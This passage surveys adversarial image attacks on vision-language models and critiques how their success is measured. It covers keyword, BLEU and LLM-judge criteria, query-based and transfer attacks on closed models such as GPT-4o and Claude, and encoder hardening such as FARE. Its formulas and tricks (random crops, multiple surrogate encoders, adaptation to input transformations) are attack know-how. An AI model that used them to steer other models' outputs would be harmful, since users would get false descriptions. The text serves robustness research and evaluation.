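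When the model samples its answers, an image can meet this criterion without being attacked. Two captions sampled for the same clean image match with probability Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability of caption i. If the model divides its probability evenly among five good captions, they match 5 × 0.2² = 20% of the time, so 80% of unaltered images would count as successfully attacked.

In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured how much a loose and a strict criterion for success can differ. They added perturbations of up to 16/255 to seven photographs to try to make four open models mention a chosen target, such as a web address. They then compared 6,615 answers with the answers to the clean photographs. A program that looks for shared runs of characters found a disturbance in 66.4% of the pairs, but content related to the target appeared in only 50 pairs (0.756%), and the exact target phrase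 in two.

The 66.4% figure averages BLIP-2, which supplied a third of the pairs and whose answers never changed, with the other models, whose answers changed at least 99% of the time. An LLM judge found a substantial or complete change in only 46.6% of all pairs. If the program also flagged all of those pairs, about three in ten of the changes it found were slight at most.

### Keywords and the KMRScore

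A keyword test checks whether a word such as "cat" appears in the output. Captions with different wordings can pass, but so can "There is no cat in this picture". If the attack was meant to replace a dog with a cat, a caption that mentions both animals also passes a test for "cat" alone.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, tried to make keyword tests more consistent with the Keyword Matching Rate, or KMRScore. They label each target photograph by hand with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and compute

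KMR = keywords that match the output / keywords for the target photograph

GPT-4o matches the keywords and accepts words of similar meaning, such as "chew" for "bite". An attack counts as a success if the share of keywords matched reaches a cutoff, which is set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. Li and colleagues describe these cutoffs as at least one keyword, over half of them and all of them. The first two descriptions don't always fit, because one match out of five is 0.2, which misses the lowest cutoff, and two out of four reaches the middle cutoff without being over half.

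The puppy caption shows a more serious problem, because it passes the two lower cutoffs without mentioning a cat. "Resting" matches "lying" and "steps" matches "steps", so it scores 0.67. The clean caption, "A dog lying on stone steps", also scores 0.67. Source and target photographs in real tests usually have less in common, but accidental matches probably still occur. In Li and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, an older attack called AttackVLM scored 8% at the lowest cutoff whether the budget was 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255. Since the rate stayed the same when the budget quadrupled, it may be the rate of accidental matches. Scoring the captions of the clean photographs against the same keywords would show whether it is.

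### Overlap with reference captions

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many word sequences an output shares with a reference text:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and B penalizes outputs shorter than the reference. An untargeted attack looks successful when the score against the clean or human caption falls.

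"A cat lying on stone steps" shares five of its six words with the clean caption, three of its five two-word sequences, two of its four three-word sequences and one of its three four-word sequences. Its BLEU score is (5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4) = 0.54. The puppy caption shares no two-word sequence with the clean one, so it scores 0, the same as the repeated symbols. BLEU therefore rates the puppy caption, a harmless paraphrase, as a total failure of the model, and the cat caption, a false description, as the best of the four. Counting only single words raises the puppy caption's score to 0.49, but the cat caption still scores higher, at 0.83.

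CIDEr, which was designed for image captions, gives common words less weight. It turns each caption into a list of its word sequences, weighted by their rarity across the dataset, and averages the cosine similarity between the output and several human captions. Replacing "dog" therefore lowers the score more than replacing "on", but "puppy" adds nothing to the score unless one of the human captions contains it. A reader can't compute CIDEr for a single caption by hand, because the weights depend on the whole dataset. Published scores are not percentages and often exceed 100.

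Papers usually report the average score over many photographs, which hides what happened to each one. If CIDEr falls from 100 to 50, the attack may have ruined half of the captions or made the model reword all of them.

### Similarity of meaning

Researchers can also compare two texts by the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. This allows for paraphrase, since "puppy" and "dog" should have similar vectors, but the scores are hard to interpret. For the target "Unknown", Ai and colleagues report average similarities of 0.80 to 0.88 after their attack. The outputs for clean images, which presumably described the pictures normally, already scored between 0.37 and 0.52, so a similarity of 0.8 is much weaker evidence of success than it seems.

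An average similarity can't be converted into a success rate either. Suppose clean outputs score 0.45 and attacked ones average 0.84. That average could arise if 71% of the attacked outputs exactly matched the target, "Unknown", and scored 1, while the rest were no closer to it than before. It could also arise if every attacked output scored 0.84 and none matched exactly. Ai and colleagues define targeted success as an exact match but stop their search once the similarity exceeds 0.8, so their averages don't show how often the attack met their definition.

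The search also uses CLIP similarity to decide which changes to the image to keep. Guiding and grading an attack with the same measure favours outputs that score well because of the measure's quirks. The scores barely changed when Ai and colleagues replaced CLIP with another text encoder, but this tests for the problem only if the search still used CLIP.

### Lost accuracy and raised entropy

When test questions have reference answers, researchers often report how far accuracy falls. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses this drop as the success rate for untargeted attacks on visual grounding, a task in which the model draws a box around the object that a phrase describes. For targeted attacks, it counts a success when the model's box and a box chosen by the attacker share more than half of the total area they cover together.

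A drop in accuracy can understate the effect of an attack, because answers the attack corrects offset those it spoils. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and an attack spoils 25 of those answers but corrects 5 wrong ones. Accuracy falls by 20 points, although the attack spoiled 42% of the correct answers. The drop also can't exceed the clean accuracy, so a model that starts at 40% can't lose 50 points and may look more robust than a better model. And if the grader accepts only "dog", it counts "puppy" as an error.

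Hoscilowicz and Janicki report an entropy ratio, which compares entropy under attack with a clean or random-noise baseline. The ratio is not calculated from the generated text, so it doesn't depend on wording, but it can be high even when the answer stays the same. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 98% on the clean image and 80% on the attacked one, with the rest going to one other word. Entropy rises from about 0.1 to 0.5, a ratio of about 5, but greedy decoding still produces "dog".

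For models that don't reveal their probabilities, Hoscilowicz and Janicki judged the text instead. They counted an attack as successful only if the description was clearly unrelated to the image. They recorded refusals separately, and they counted a reply that called the picture noise as a failed attack. The rule about noise is reasonable because an attacker with no limit on pixel changes can turn the picture into noise, and "noise" is then the correct description.

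### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can count "puppy" as a match for "dog", which string comparisons can't. In Li and colleagues' version, the attacked model captions both the altered image and the target image, and the judge rates the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. The attack counts as a success if the rating is above 0.3.

The judge's instructions define ratings of 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar", for texts that share a general theme. The puppy caption could fall in this range because it and the target caption both describe an animal resting on steps. The caption of the unaltered photograph could fall there too. The instructions also tell the judge not to penalize extra information that doesn't contradict the other text, so "A cat beside a dog on steps" may score well even though it still mentions the dog.

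Li and colleagues tested two attacks on 1,000 images at several cutoffs. These are the success rates on GPT-4o, in percent.

| Cutoff | AnyAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41.9 | 86.8 |
| 0.4 | 8.2 | 61.4 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 61.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 39.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.0 | 5.6 |

Raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.4 removes 29% of M-Attack's successes and 80% of AnyAttack's. The rates at 0.4 and 0.5 are identical, so the judge seems to use only a few round values, and a small change in the cutoff can reclassify hundreds of images. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack led M-Attack by 21.1% to 19.4% at a cutoff of 0.3 and trailed it by 4.6% to 5.5% at 0.4, although gaps this small could be due to chance.

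The keyword scores suggest that 0.3 is too low. On a smaller set of 100 images, the judge counted 95% as successes for M-Attack on GPT-4o, but only 82% matched at least a quarter of the target's keywords, the lowest KMRScore cutoff. At least 13 images therefore passed the judge but missed that cutoff. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, November 2026) still followed the caption-similarity protocol of these earlier attacks.

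### Asking whether image and text match

Another protocol is to ask a model whether a text fits an image. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (July 2026) ask the attacked model itself. They tell it to overlook minor details and to reply "match" or "mismatch" with a short explanation. Any valid reply that contains the "mismatch" label counts as a success. They ask once per pair and don't score the explanation.

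Their attack alters the image's pixels by up to 2/255 and also replaces one word of the text. If "dog" becomes "sofa", "mismatch" is the right answer, but the attack still counts as a success. In one of their retrieval tests, where a model has to find the text that belongs to an image, replacing a word alone succeeded 29.2% of the time, and changing the pixels alone succeeded 8.3% of the time. Much of the mismatch rate may therefore come from the changed text.

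Ren and colleagues also don't report how often the models answer "mismatch" for unaltered pairs. Under four attacks, LLaVA-Mistral-7B gave that answer 90% to 94% of the time, compared with 51% to 71% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA may be easier to fool, or it may reject most pairs, altered or not. The paper's retrieval tests avoid this ambiguity by counting only pairs that the model matched correctly before the attack.

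*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses a separate vision-language model, with a different architecture from the attacked one, to judge whether an attack succeeded. This judge receives the clean image and the attacked model's description, and the attack succeeds if the judge finds that they don't match. It never receives the altered image, so the perturbation can't affect its judgment.

Of the four captions, this criterion would probably reject only the one about the puppy. Whether it ought to accept the repeated symbols depends on the attacker's aim, because they would stop an automated agent from using a website but wouldn't deceive a person. The judge would also accept errors that the model makes without any attack, unless the researchers first exclude photographs that the model misdescribes before they are altered.

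### How well judges agree with people

In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (November 2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues tested how much the choice of evaluator matters by applying eight automated evaluators to the same outputs. The outputs came from text-only models, and the evaluators judged whether they were harmful, so the results apply to image attacks only by analogy.

The first author labelled 1,040 outputs and counted 48 as successes. For the 520 outputs from Llama-3, the human labels gave a success rate of 5.0%, while the evaluators' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two evaluators gave opposite results for which of two models was more vulnerable, although the human labels showed little difference between the models.

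Wan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of outputs on which the evaluator and the human agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, if each gave the same number of "success" verdicts but assigned them to outputs at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

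The correction matters because successes were rare. The table uses the published counts of errors, with an imaginary evaluator in the last row.

| Evaluator | Successes counted | Missed | False alarms | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, yes or no, with criteria | 47 | 9 | 8 | 98.4% | 0.81 |
| LLM judge, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 48 | 16 | 16 | 96.9% | 0.65 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 21 | 6 | 97.4% | 0.65 |
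| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 35 | 45 | 92.3% | 0.21 |
| Always answers "failure" | 0 | 48 | 0 | 95.4% | 0 |

For OpenAI Moderation, chance agreement is 90.3%, so κ = (0.923 − 0.903) / (1 − 0.903) ≈ 0.21. A useless evaluator that rejected every output would agree with the human more often than this one did, but its κ would be 0.

The judge with the 1–5 scale counted as many successes as the human, but a third of the cases it counted were ones the human did not count as successes. A matching success rate therefore doesn't show that a judge is reliable, because misses and false alarms can cancel out on one attack or model and may not on the next.

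That judge's results also depended on the cutoff. Counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, but counting only the maximum score gave 1.3% and lowered κ from 0.65 to 0.31. With another judge, which scored from 0 to 10, the success rate varied only from 5.6% to 6.2% across cutoffs, because most scores were at one end of the scale or the other. Checking several cutoffs therefore shows whether the choice matters for a given judge.

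Some of the disagreement arose because evaluators used different criteria for harm, not because they made mistakes. Wan and colleagues treat their own labels as one reference rather than the truth. Of the 76 papers they reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

Whether a caption describes a cat is a more factual question than whether a text is harmful, so judges may agree with people more often on image attacks. Partial successes would still be hard to judge, since two people could reasonably disagree about whether "A cat beside a dog on steps" counts if the instructions didn't mention the dog.

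### The missing human check for image attacks

No comparable study seems to exist in which several judges and human annotators score the same outputs from attacked images. Li and colleagues reviewed 20% of the KMRScore outputs by hand for consistency, a weaker check than measuring agreement with independent annotators. *Grounding-Driven Attack* claims that such judges agree well with people, citing other work.

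Liu and Lao come closest, but the labeller they describe as human in their calibration check was Claude Opus 4.7. Their κ of 0.77 for the presence of target content therefore measures agreement between two language models, which could share the same mistakes.

The sample also contained few successes. Liu and Lao drew 100 pairs by stratified random sampling, which should yield about one success at a rate of 0.756%, so they added ten known cases. The κ depends mostly on those ten. They can show that the judge recognizes clear successes, but not how often it would raise a false alarm across 6,615 pairs. With only 50 reported successes, a few dozen false alarms would change the result completely.

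### Controls that a result needs

Some errors in a success rate come from the judge, and researchers can estimate them. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The reported rate is then

reported = s × p + f × (1 − p)

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, an attack that never works has a reported success rate of 10%, and one that works 5% of the time has a rate of 14%. If the researchers know s and f from human labels, they can solve for p:

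p = (reported − f) / (s − f)

Running the same model, questions and judge on the unaltered images (a clean baseline) gives a first estimate of f. Every "success" on these images is a false alarm or a mistake that the model makes anyway. Liu and Lao's criterion for target content includes part of this control, because it ignores content that already appears in the clean answer.

Random noise with the same budget tests whether the attack needs its carefully chosen pattern. On Otter, random noise was counted as a success about a tenth of the time. For an attack that replaces parts of the image, a better control is to blank out the same parts. Ai and colleagues did this on three models, and the outputs stayed close to the clean ones, with similarities of 0.91 to 0.93. The full attack lowered the similarities to between 0.54 and 0.56, so hiding part of the image explains little of the effect.

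Repeated sampling is necessary when the model draws its tokens at random. If an attack works on a share s of the draws, the chance that at least one of k draws succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^k. With s = 0.1 and k = 16, that is 81%. A paper that counts an image as a success if any draw succeeds could therefore report 81% when a user who asks once faces a 10% risk. Both figures can be useful, but a reader has to know which one the paper gives. The judge's verdicts can also vary. Liu and Lao report that rerunning their judge reproduces its verdicts only to within about 5% per pair. If those differences affected the verdicts on target content, they could exceed a rate of 0.756%.

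The test questions should differ from those used in the search, because an attack that closely fits one question can fail when that question is reworded. When an attack changes both the text and the image, as Ren and colleagues' does, each change also needs its own test. Pairing the original text with the altered image would show the effect of the image change alone.

Adding the target and removing the source need separate scores, as in Zhang and colleagues' four-question test. Researchers should also report how often both happen on the same image, because the separate rates don't determine this. If the target appears in 80% of the outputs and the source disappears from 30%, both happen in at least 10% and at most 30%. At 10%, most outputs show only one of the two changes. At 30%, the target replaces the source in every output where the source disappears.

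To validate a judge, human annotators have to label some of its cases without seeing its verdicts. A random sample wastes much of their effort on outputs that evaluators already agree about. In Wan and colleagues' data, all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 outputs, and the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 human-labelled successes. A random sample of 100 would include only about 11 of the disputed outputs. Researchers could first run two or three cheap judges, then have people label every case on which the judges disagree, plus a random sample of the rest to catch mistakes the judges share.

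The number of different photographs also limits what a test can show. With 100 photographs and a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Asking more questions about each photograph reduces it little if the answers for the same photograph tend to succeed or fail together. Liu and Lao's 6,615 pairs come from seven photographs, and their few successes were concentrated on images that resemble screenshots or documents. A different choice of seven photographs might have produced several times as many successes, or none.

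## What the losses achieve on closed and hardened models

Developers of most commercial vision-language models keep the parameters secret, so an attacker can't compute a gradient and has to rely on queries or on transfer from surrogate models. With an open model, the attacker can see everything, so developers have to make the model itself less sensitive to small changes in its input.

### Searching with only the returned text

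Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, used the replies to estimate a gradient. A text encoder turns the reply and the target text into vectors, and their similarity is the score s(x) of image x. The attacker adds N random patterns δₙ to the image, scaled by σ, asks the model about each version and computes

∇s(x) ≈ (1/Nσ) Σₙ [ s(x + σδₙ) − s(x) ] · δₙ

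Suppose the model currently writes "A dog lying on stone steps", the target is "A cat lying on stone steps", and the similarity between them is 0.80 (all scores here are invented). One random pattern changes the reply to "A striped animal on steps", which scores 0.84. Another changes it to "A puppy on steps", which scores 0.77. The estimate adds the first pattern and subtracts the second with slightly less weight. The rest don't change the reply, so the estimate ignores them.

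Zhao and colleagues state that the estimate becomes unbiased as σ shrinks and N grows, which is true if the score is smooth. Under greedy decoding, however, the reply changes in jumps. If σ is tiny, every version of the image gets the same reply, so every difference is zero and the estimate gives no direction. The patterns have to be large enough to change words, so the method measures a trend over a neighbourhood of the image rather than the slope at one point.

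Their search used 100 queries per step for eight steps, about 800 per image, and started from an image already attacked on a surrogate model. The victims were open models that the researchers treated as closed. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the scores are average similarities between the reply and the target text.

| Model | Clean image | Surrogate attack | Surrogate attack plus queries |
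|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

On LLaVA and Img2Prompt, nearly all of the gain came from the queries.

Ai and colleagues later tried to do without the surrogate. Their attack, HardPatch, divides the picture into 49 patches and blanks out each in turn to find the one that changes the reply most. It replaces that patch with noise, then tries random changes to the noise. For each change it records only whether the reply moved closer to the target, and it averages the changes that helped. If the result isn't good enough, it moves on to the next patch, up to a limit of four, or about 8% of the picture. On LLaVA-1.5, similarity to the target "Unknown" in a classification task was 0.88 with patches chosen this way and 0.73 with randomly chosen ones.

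They call this the first "hard-label" attack on such models, meaning one that uses only the returned answer. But Zhao and colleagues' query stage also used only the returned answer, and differed mainly in its starting image.

HardPatch reached an average similarity of 0.76 on GPT-4V and 0.77 on Claude 3.5, two models their developers replaced long ago. The search stops once similarity reaches 0.8, and both averages are lower, so it must have run out of patches on some images before reaching that level.

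Ai and colleagues report 100 to 300 queries per image, which is hard to reconcile with their settings. These use 49 queries to rank the patches and 200 for each step of the search, so one step would already bring the total to 249, and the full 100 steps on a single patch would take 20,000. About 250 queries would be practical against a paid service, but sending 20,000 near-identical images would be expensive and easy for the provider to notice.

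### Matching image features on open models

Most attacks on closed models send no queries during the search. They compute a feature loss on surrogate encoders, usually open versions of CLIP. Zhao and colleagues compared two such losses:

image to text: maximize f(x + δ) · g(target text)

image to image: maximize f(x + δ) · f(target image)

Here f and g are the surrogate's image and text encoders, and an image generator produces the target image from the target text. Neither loss involves generating text.

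M-Attack, by Li and colleagues, makes two additions to the image-to-image loss. At every step, it enlarges a random crop of the attacked image and aligns the crop with the target, and it averages the loss over three CLIP encoders. Cropping keeps the search from relying on a pattern that only works when the encoder sees the whole picture. Without cropping, the attacked image came closest to the target on the surrogates but fooled the closed models least often. Using one encoder instead of three cut success by about 40%.

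Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement*, combine the two losses. A generated picture of a luggage cart also contains a background, and the image-to-image loss copies that too. They found that the two gradients opposed each other on 15.5% of images at the first step and on 83.5% near the end. When that happens, they remove the part of the image gradient g_I that works against the text gradient g_T:

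g_I′ = g_I − (g_I · g_T / ‖g_T‖²) g_T

For example, if g_T = (1, 0) and g_I = (−1, 2), mixing them with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives (−0.4, 1.4), which moves away from the text target. Correcting the image gradient to (0, 2) changes the mixture to (0.3, 1.4).

*Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2025) also uses both image and text information. An open captioner describes the attacked image after every step, and the loss compares a weighted sum of the image and caption vectors with the same sum for the target and for the clean image. The generated text therefore guides the search only through its vector.

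V-Attack, by Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), tries to change one object and leave the rest of the scene alone. An encoder's final patch vectors mix in information from the whole picture, so the attack uses the value vectors vᵢ from the last attention block, which stay closer to the content of their own patch. It selects the patches that best match the source word and maximizes

Σᵢ [ cos(vᵢ, "cat") − cos(vᵢ, "dog") ]

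The second term penalizes the dog directly, which the plain text-level loss for "cat" does not do.

### Results on closed models

| Attack | Budget | Results | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 16/255 | GPT-4o 95%, Gemini 2.0 78%, Claude 3.5 29% | LLM judge rates similarity above 0.3 |
| Text-guided refinement | 16/255 | GPT-4o 96%, Gemini 2.0 86% | LLM judge rates similarity above 0.3 |
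| V-Attack, captions | 16/255 | GPT-4o 0.67, GPT-5 0.53, Gemini 2.5 0.45, Claude 4 0.26 | average of scores 0, 0.5 and 1 |
| Chain of Attack (open models only) | 8/255 | UniDiffuser 94.2%, LLaVA-7B 14.5%, LLaVA-13B 12.3% | average of scores 0, 0.5 and 1 |

A budget of 16/255 is large, and attacks with smaller budgets succeed much less often. At 8/255, M-Attack succeeded on 82% of images with GPT-4o, 46% with Gemini 2.0 and 5% with Claude 3.5. At 4/255, the rates were 26%, 11% and 1%. The criterion for success is also loose. Even at 16/255, only 13% of GPT-4o's descriptions matched every keyword of the target picture.

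The difference between M-Attack and text-guided refinement is smaller than the papers suggest. Huang and colleagues measured a success rate of 82% for M-Attack on GPT-4o, compared with 96% for their own method. They describe a test on 200 images, but every success rate they report is an even percentage, which would be very unlikely unless the judge scored only 50 of them. If so, their correction for conflicting gradients, which raised success from 92% to 96%, changed the outcome on two images.

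The averages for V-Attack and Chain of Attack aren't success rates, because a half-successful reply earns half a point. GPT-5's 0.53 could mean that anywhere from 7% to 53% of the replies made the full substitution. Xie and colleagues also report how often the model was fooled at all, which makes it possible to separate the two outcomes. If t is the share of full successes and h the share of half successes, then

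average = t + h/2 and fooled = t + h, so t = 2 × average − fooled

This gives a full success rate of 2 × 14.5 − 28.4 = 0.6% for LLaVA-7B and 0.3% for LLaVA-13B. If the published columns follow the paper's definitions, the attack almost never made LLaVA describe the target, and most of the 14.5% for LLaVA-7B is half credit for replies that matched neither the original picture nor the target. On UniDiffuser, the full success rate is 89.5%.

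The choice of surrogate seems to explain the results of Xie and colleagues better than their own conclusion that larger models are more resistant to these attacks. They used one small CLIP encoder, and raising the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 barely changed LLaVA's replies. When Huang and colleagues tested M-Attack with three encoders at 16/255, it succeeded on 84% of images with LLaVA-13B, although their criterion for success was more lenient. V-Attack's results also suggest that the surrogate matters. When its only surrogate was LLaVA's own image encoder, it scored 0.55 on LLaVA's captions but 0.28 on InternVL's and 0.21 on DeepSeek-VL's.

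Reasoning models were no safer from M-Attack, which succeeded on 94% of images with OpenAI's o1. With Claude 3.7, it succeeded on 35% in reasoning mode and 37% in ordinary mode. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's reasoning and ordinary versions share a vision component, and that the reasoning happens only in text. M-Attack and V-Attack both scored lowest on Claude, although HardPatch, which queries the model directly, did about as well on Claude 3.5 as on GPT-4V. Claude's image encoder may be less like CLIP than the other models' encoders, but Anthropic hasn't published the design, so this is a guess.

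Newer models have replaced all of these. Jia, Qin and colleagues (October 2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, name GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as examples of widely used closed models. They report that their attack consistently did better than earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed models, but that ranking doesn't show how often it succeeds.

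Jia and colleagues' attack groups the patch vectors of each picture into clusters, then pairs the attacked picture's clusters with the target's. The standard pairing method, optimal transport, must pair every cluster. If the attacked picture shows stone steps and the target shows only a cat on grass, the steps get matched with something unrelated, which misdirects the search for a perturbation. The attack lets poorly matched clusters stay partly unpaired. It also varies the brightness and colour balance during the search, so that the perturbation depends less on one encoder.

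Other evidence on 2026 models is also limited. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 and a model it labels both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. All three described an attacked image of a panda as a dog. For an attacked image of a bird, the replies were vaguer and mentioned metallic or scissor-like features. These are selected examples and don't give a rate. Ren and colleagues found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models, but they asked the models whether an image matched a text, and their attack had changed both.

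### Why feature losses dominate

A feature loss takes less compute than a text-level loss because each step runs only the vision encoder forwards and backwards, rather than the whole model. In the four open models that Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, the encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters.

An attack that needs few resources doesn't always control the answer. With a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the untargeted attack changed the meaning of at least 93% of descriptions on every model. The targeted version succeeded on 41% of images with Granite-Vision, 26% with FastVLM, 9% with Qwen2.5-VL and 2% with Phi-3.5-Vision. The attacker had access to the victim model's own encoder, so poor transfer can't explain the failures.

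Feature losses also target the image encoder, the part that different models are most likely to have in common. Two models may use different vocabularies, prompt formats and language models, but their image encoders often learned from similar pairs of pictures and captions. A text-level gradient passes through the surrogate's language model before it reaches the pixels, so the search may exploit quirks of that language model that the victim lacks. The attacks on generated text described earlier do transfer poorly, including the entropy attack at small budgets.

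This explanation is plausible, but the experiments cited for it mostly don't test it. Zhao and colleagues found that the image-to-image loss transferred better than the image-to-text loss, and they suspected overfitting. On one surrogate, the image-to-text attack raised the similarity between image and target text to 0.57, while an image that actually showed the target scored only 0.31. That gap does look like overfitting. But the "text" in this loss is a CLIP vector, and the surrogate has no language model that the attack could overfit to.

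The difference between image and text targets is also inconsistent. In the transfer test of Zhao and colleagues, the image-to-image loss scored far higher than the image-to-text loss on BLIP (0.755 against 0.483) but about the same on LLaVA (0.400 against 0.397). The BLIP figure is doubtful, because all six image-to-text scores for BLIP are identical to those for BLIP-2, a different model, so one row is probably a copying mistake. With crops and three encoders, Huang and colleagues got 74% on GPT-4o from the text target alone and 82% from the image target alone. A text target isn't a handicap in itself, since V-Attack, which uses only words as targets, scored higher than M-Attack on all four models in its main comparison.

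Feature losses also overfit to the surrogates. M-Attack without crops came closest to the target on the surrogates but transferred worst, and *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes the weak transfer of earlier attacks to their reliance on the encoder's final layer. The successful attacks all include some remedy, such as crops, several encoders or changes in lighting. Researchers have rarely added such remedies to text-level losses. They usually compute these losses on one model and require the victim to produce an exact phrase, while a feature attack counts as successful if the victim's description is roughly similar to the target.

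A fair test would compute both losses on the same open vision-language models, built on several different language models, and use the same crops, budget and judge. None of these studies does that, so the success of feature losses on closed models shows that they work well in practice, but not that text-level losses can't transfer.

### Retraining the vision encoder

If most attacks act through the vision encoder, a developer can try to make the encoder harder to disturb. Schlarmann and colleagues did this in 2024 with a method called FARE. Let φ_orig be CLIP's original image encoder and φ the copy under training. For every training photograph x, FARE minimizes

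max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖ φ(z) − φ_orig(x) ‖²

Projected gradient descent searches for the perturbed image whose vector lies furthest from the original clean vector, and training then moves that vector back toward the original. The clean photograph is one of the images within the perturbation budget, so the same loss also keeps clean vectors close to their original values. The new encoder can therefore replace the old one in LLaVA without retraining the language model. Training needs no labels and took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

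An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder with a cross-entropy loss over ImageNet class sentences. That loss protects the distinctions between those classes but may distort everything else. It also depends only on the cosine between vectors, so doubling the length of every image vector would leave the classification unchanged but give LLaVA's language model inputs unlike those it was trained on. FARE's squared distance penalizes that change.

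To test the encoders, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the complete models with text-level losses. For each photograph, they raised the loss on several human captions or answers in turn, and stopped once the photograph's score was low enough. They then attacked the remaining photographs again with more precise arithmetic, and added targeted attacks for questions. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. The number after each method is the budget used in training, in steps of 1/255. Captions are scored with CIDEr, and the two question sets by accuracy in percent.

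| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 20.7 | 9.3 |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 27.6 | 10.9 |

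Under attack at 4/255, FARE-4 keeps about 40% of its clean caption score, while the original model keeps almost nothing. On ordinary photographs, FARE-4 scores lower than the original model, by 11% on captions, 8% on VQAv2 and 26% on TextVQA. The TextVQA loss is the largest, probably because reading letters depends on fine detail, and an encoder that ignores small changes will miss some of it. FARE-2 loses less on ordinary photographs but gives less protection against attacks.

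The 2026 successors that keep the encoder interchangeable improve only slightly on FARE. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports average gains over FARE of 1.8 CIDEr points on captions and 1.4% in question-answering accuracy at 8/255.

Malik and colleagues argue that making encoders interchangeable with CLIP limits their resistance to attacks, because their vectors have to stay close to CLIP's. They instead started with encoders that had already learned to resist attacks on a very large collection of images and captions, and trained LLaVA with them from the beginning. Under strong attacks, this raised caption scores by an average of 28 points and question-answering accuracy by 11.7% compared with the interchangeable encoders. However, with this method the developer has to train the connection and the language model again.

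They also trained the full model on attacked images, with the text-level loss in both roles:

min over θ of the average of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(y | x + δ, q; θ)

The inner search raises the loss on the correct answer y, and the outer search adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower it. This training added another 1.9 caption points and 4.3% in accuracy when it started from a robust encoder, but it made the model worse on both clean and attacked images when it started from ordinary CLIP. The language model apparently can't learn to correct vectors that no longer carry the right content.

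### How the choice of attack changes a defence's score

FARE's results show how much a robustness claim depends on the attacker's loss. One attack used a targeted loss at 4/255 to try to make LLaVA write a chosen text, such as a link to a website. Schlarmann and colleagues call the encoders trained at 4/255 "fully robust" against this attack, and their abstract states that such hidden attacks on users are no longer possible. But an untargeted loss at the same budget cut FARE-4's caption score from 102.4 to 40.9 and its VQAv2 accuracy from 68.3% to 30.5%. The attacker can no longer choose the caption but can still make it wrong, and a user may believe it.

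A weak test loss can even make an undefended model look robust. At a budget of 2/255, the patch-vector attack described earlier left LLaVA-1.5 with 42.9% accuracy on VQAv2, while the text-level attacks of Schlarmann and colleagues left it with 2.9%. The text-level attacks had an advantage because they used each question and its correct answers. But a developer who tested a useless defence with the patch loss alone could report more than 40% accuracy under attack. A feature loss is the natural choice for an attacker who doesn't know the question, but a text-level loss with several reference answers better estimates the worst case.

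Results also depend on the budget used in testing, and a test at the training budget alone can miss a further loss of accuracy at larger budgets. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested FARE-2 as an image classifier and found that its accuracy dropped from 70.6% on clean images to 44.6% at 2/255, its training budget, and to 18.6% at 4/255.

Defences that change the image before it reaches the model depend even more on what the attacker knows. Malik and colleagues applied strong random transformations to attacked images given to an unhardened model. Its scores rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean images. The attacker in this test had the model's weights but didn't know about the transformations. An attacker who knew about them could include random transformations in the search, much as M-Attack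 does with crops, and the perturbation might then survive them.
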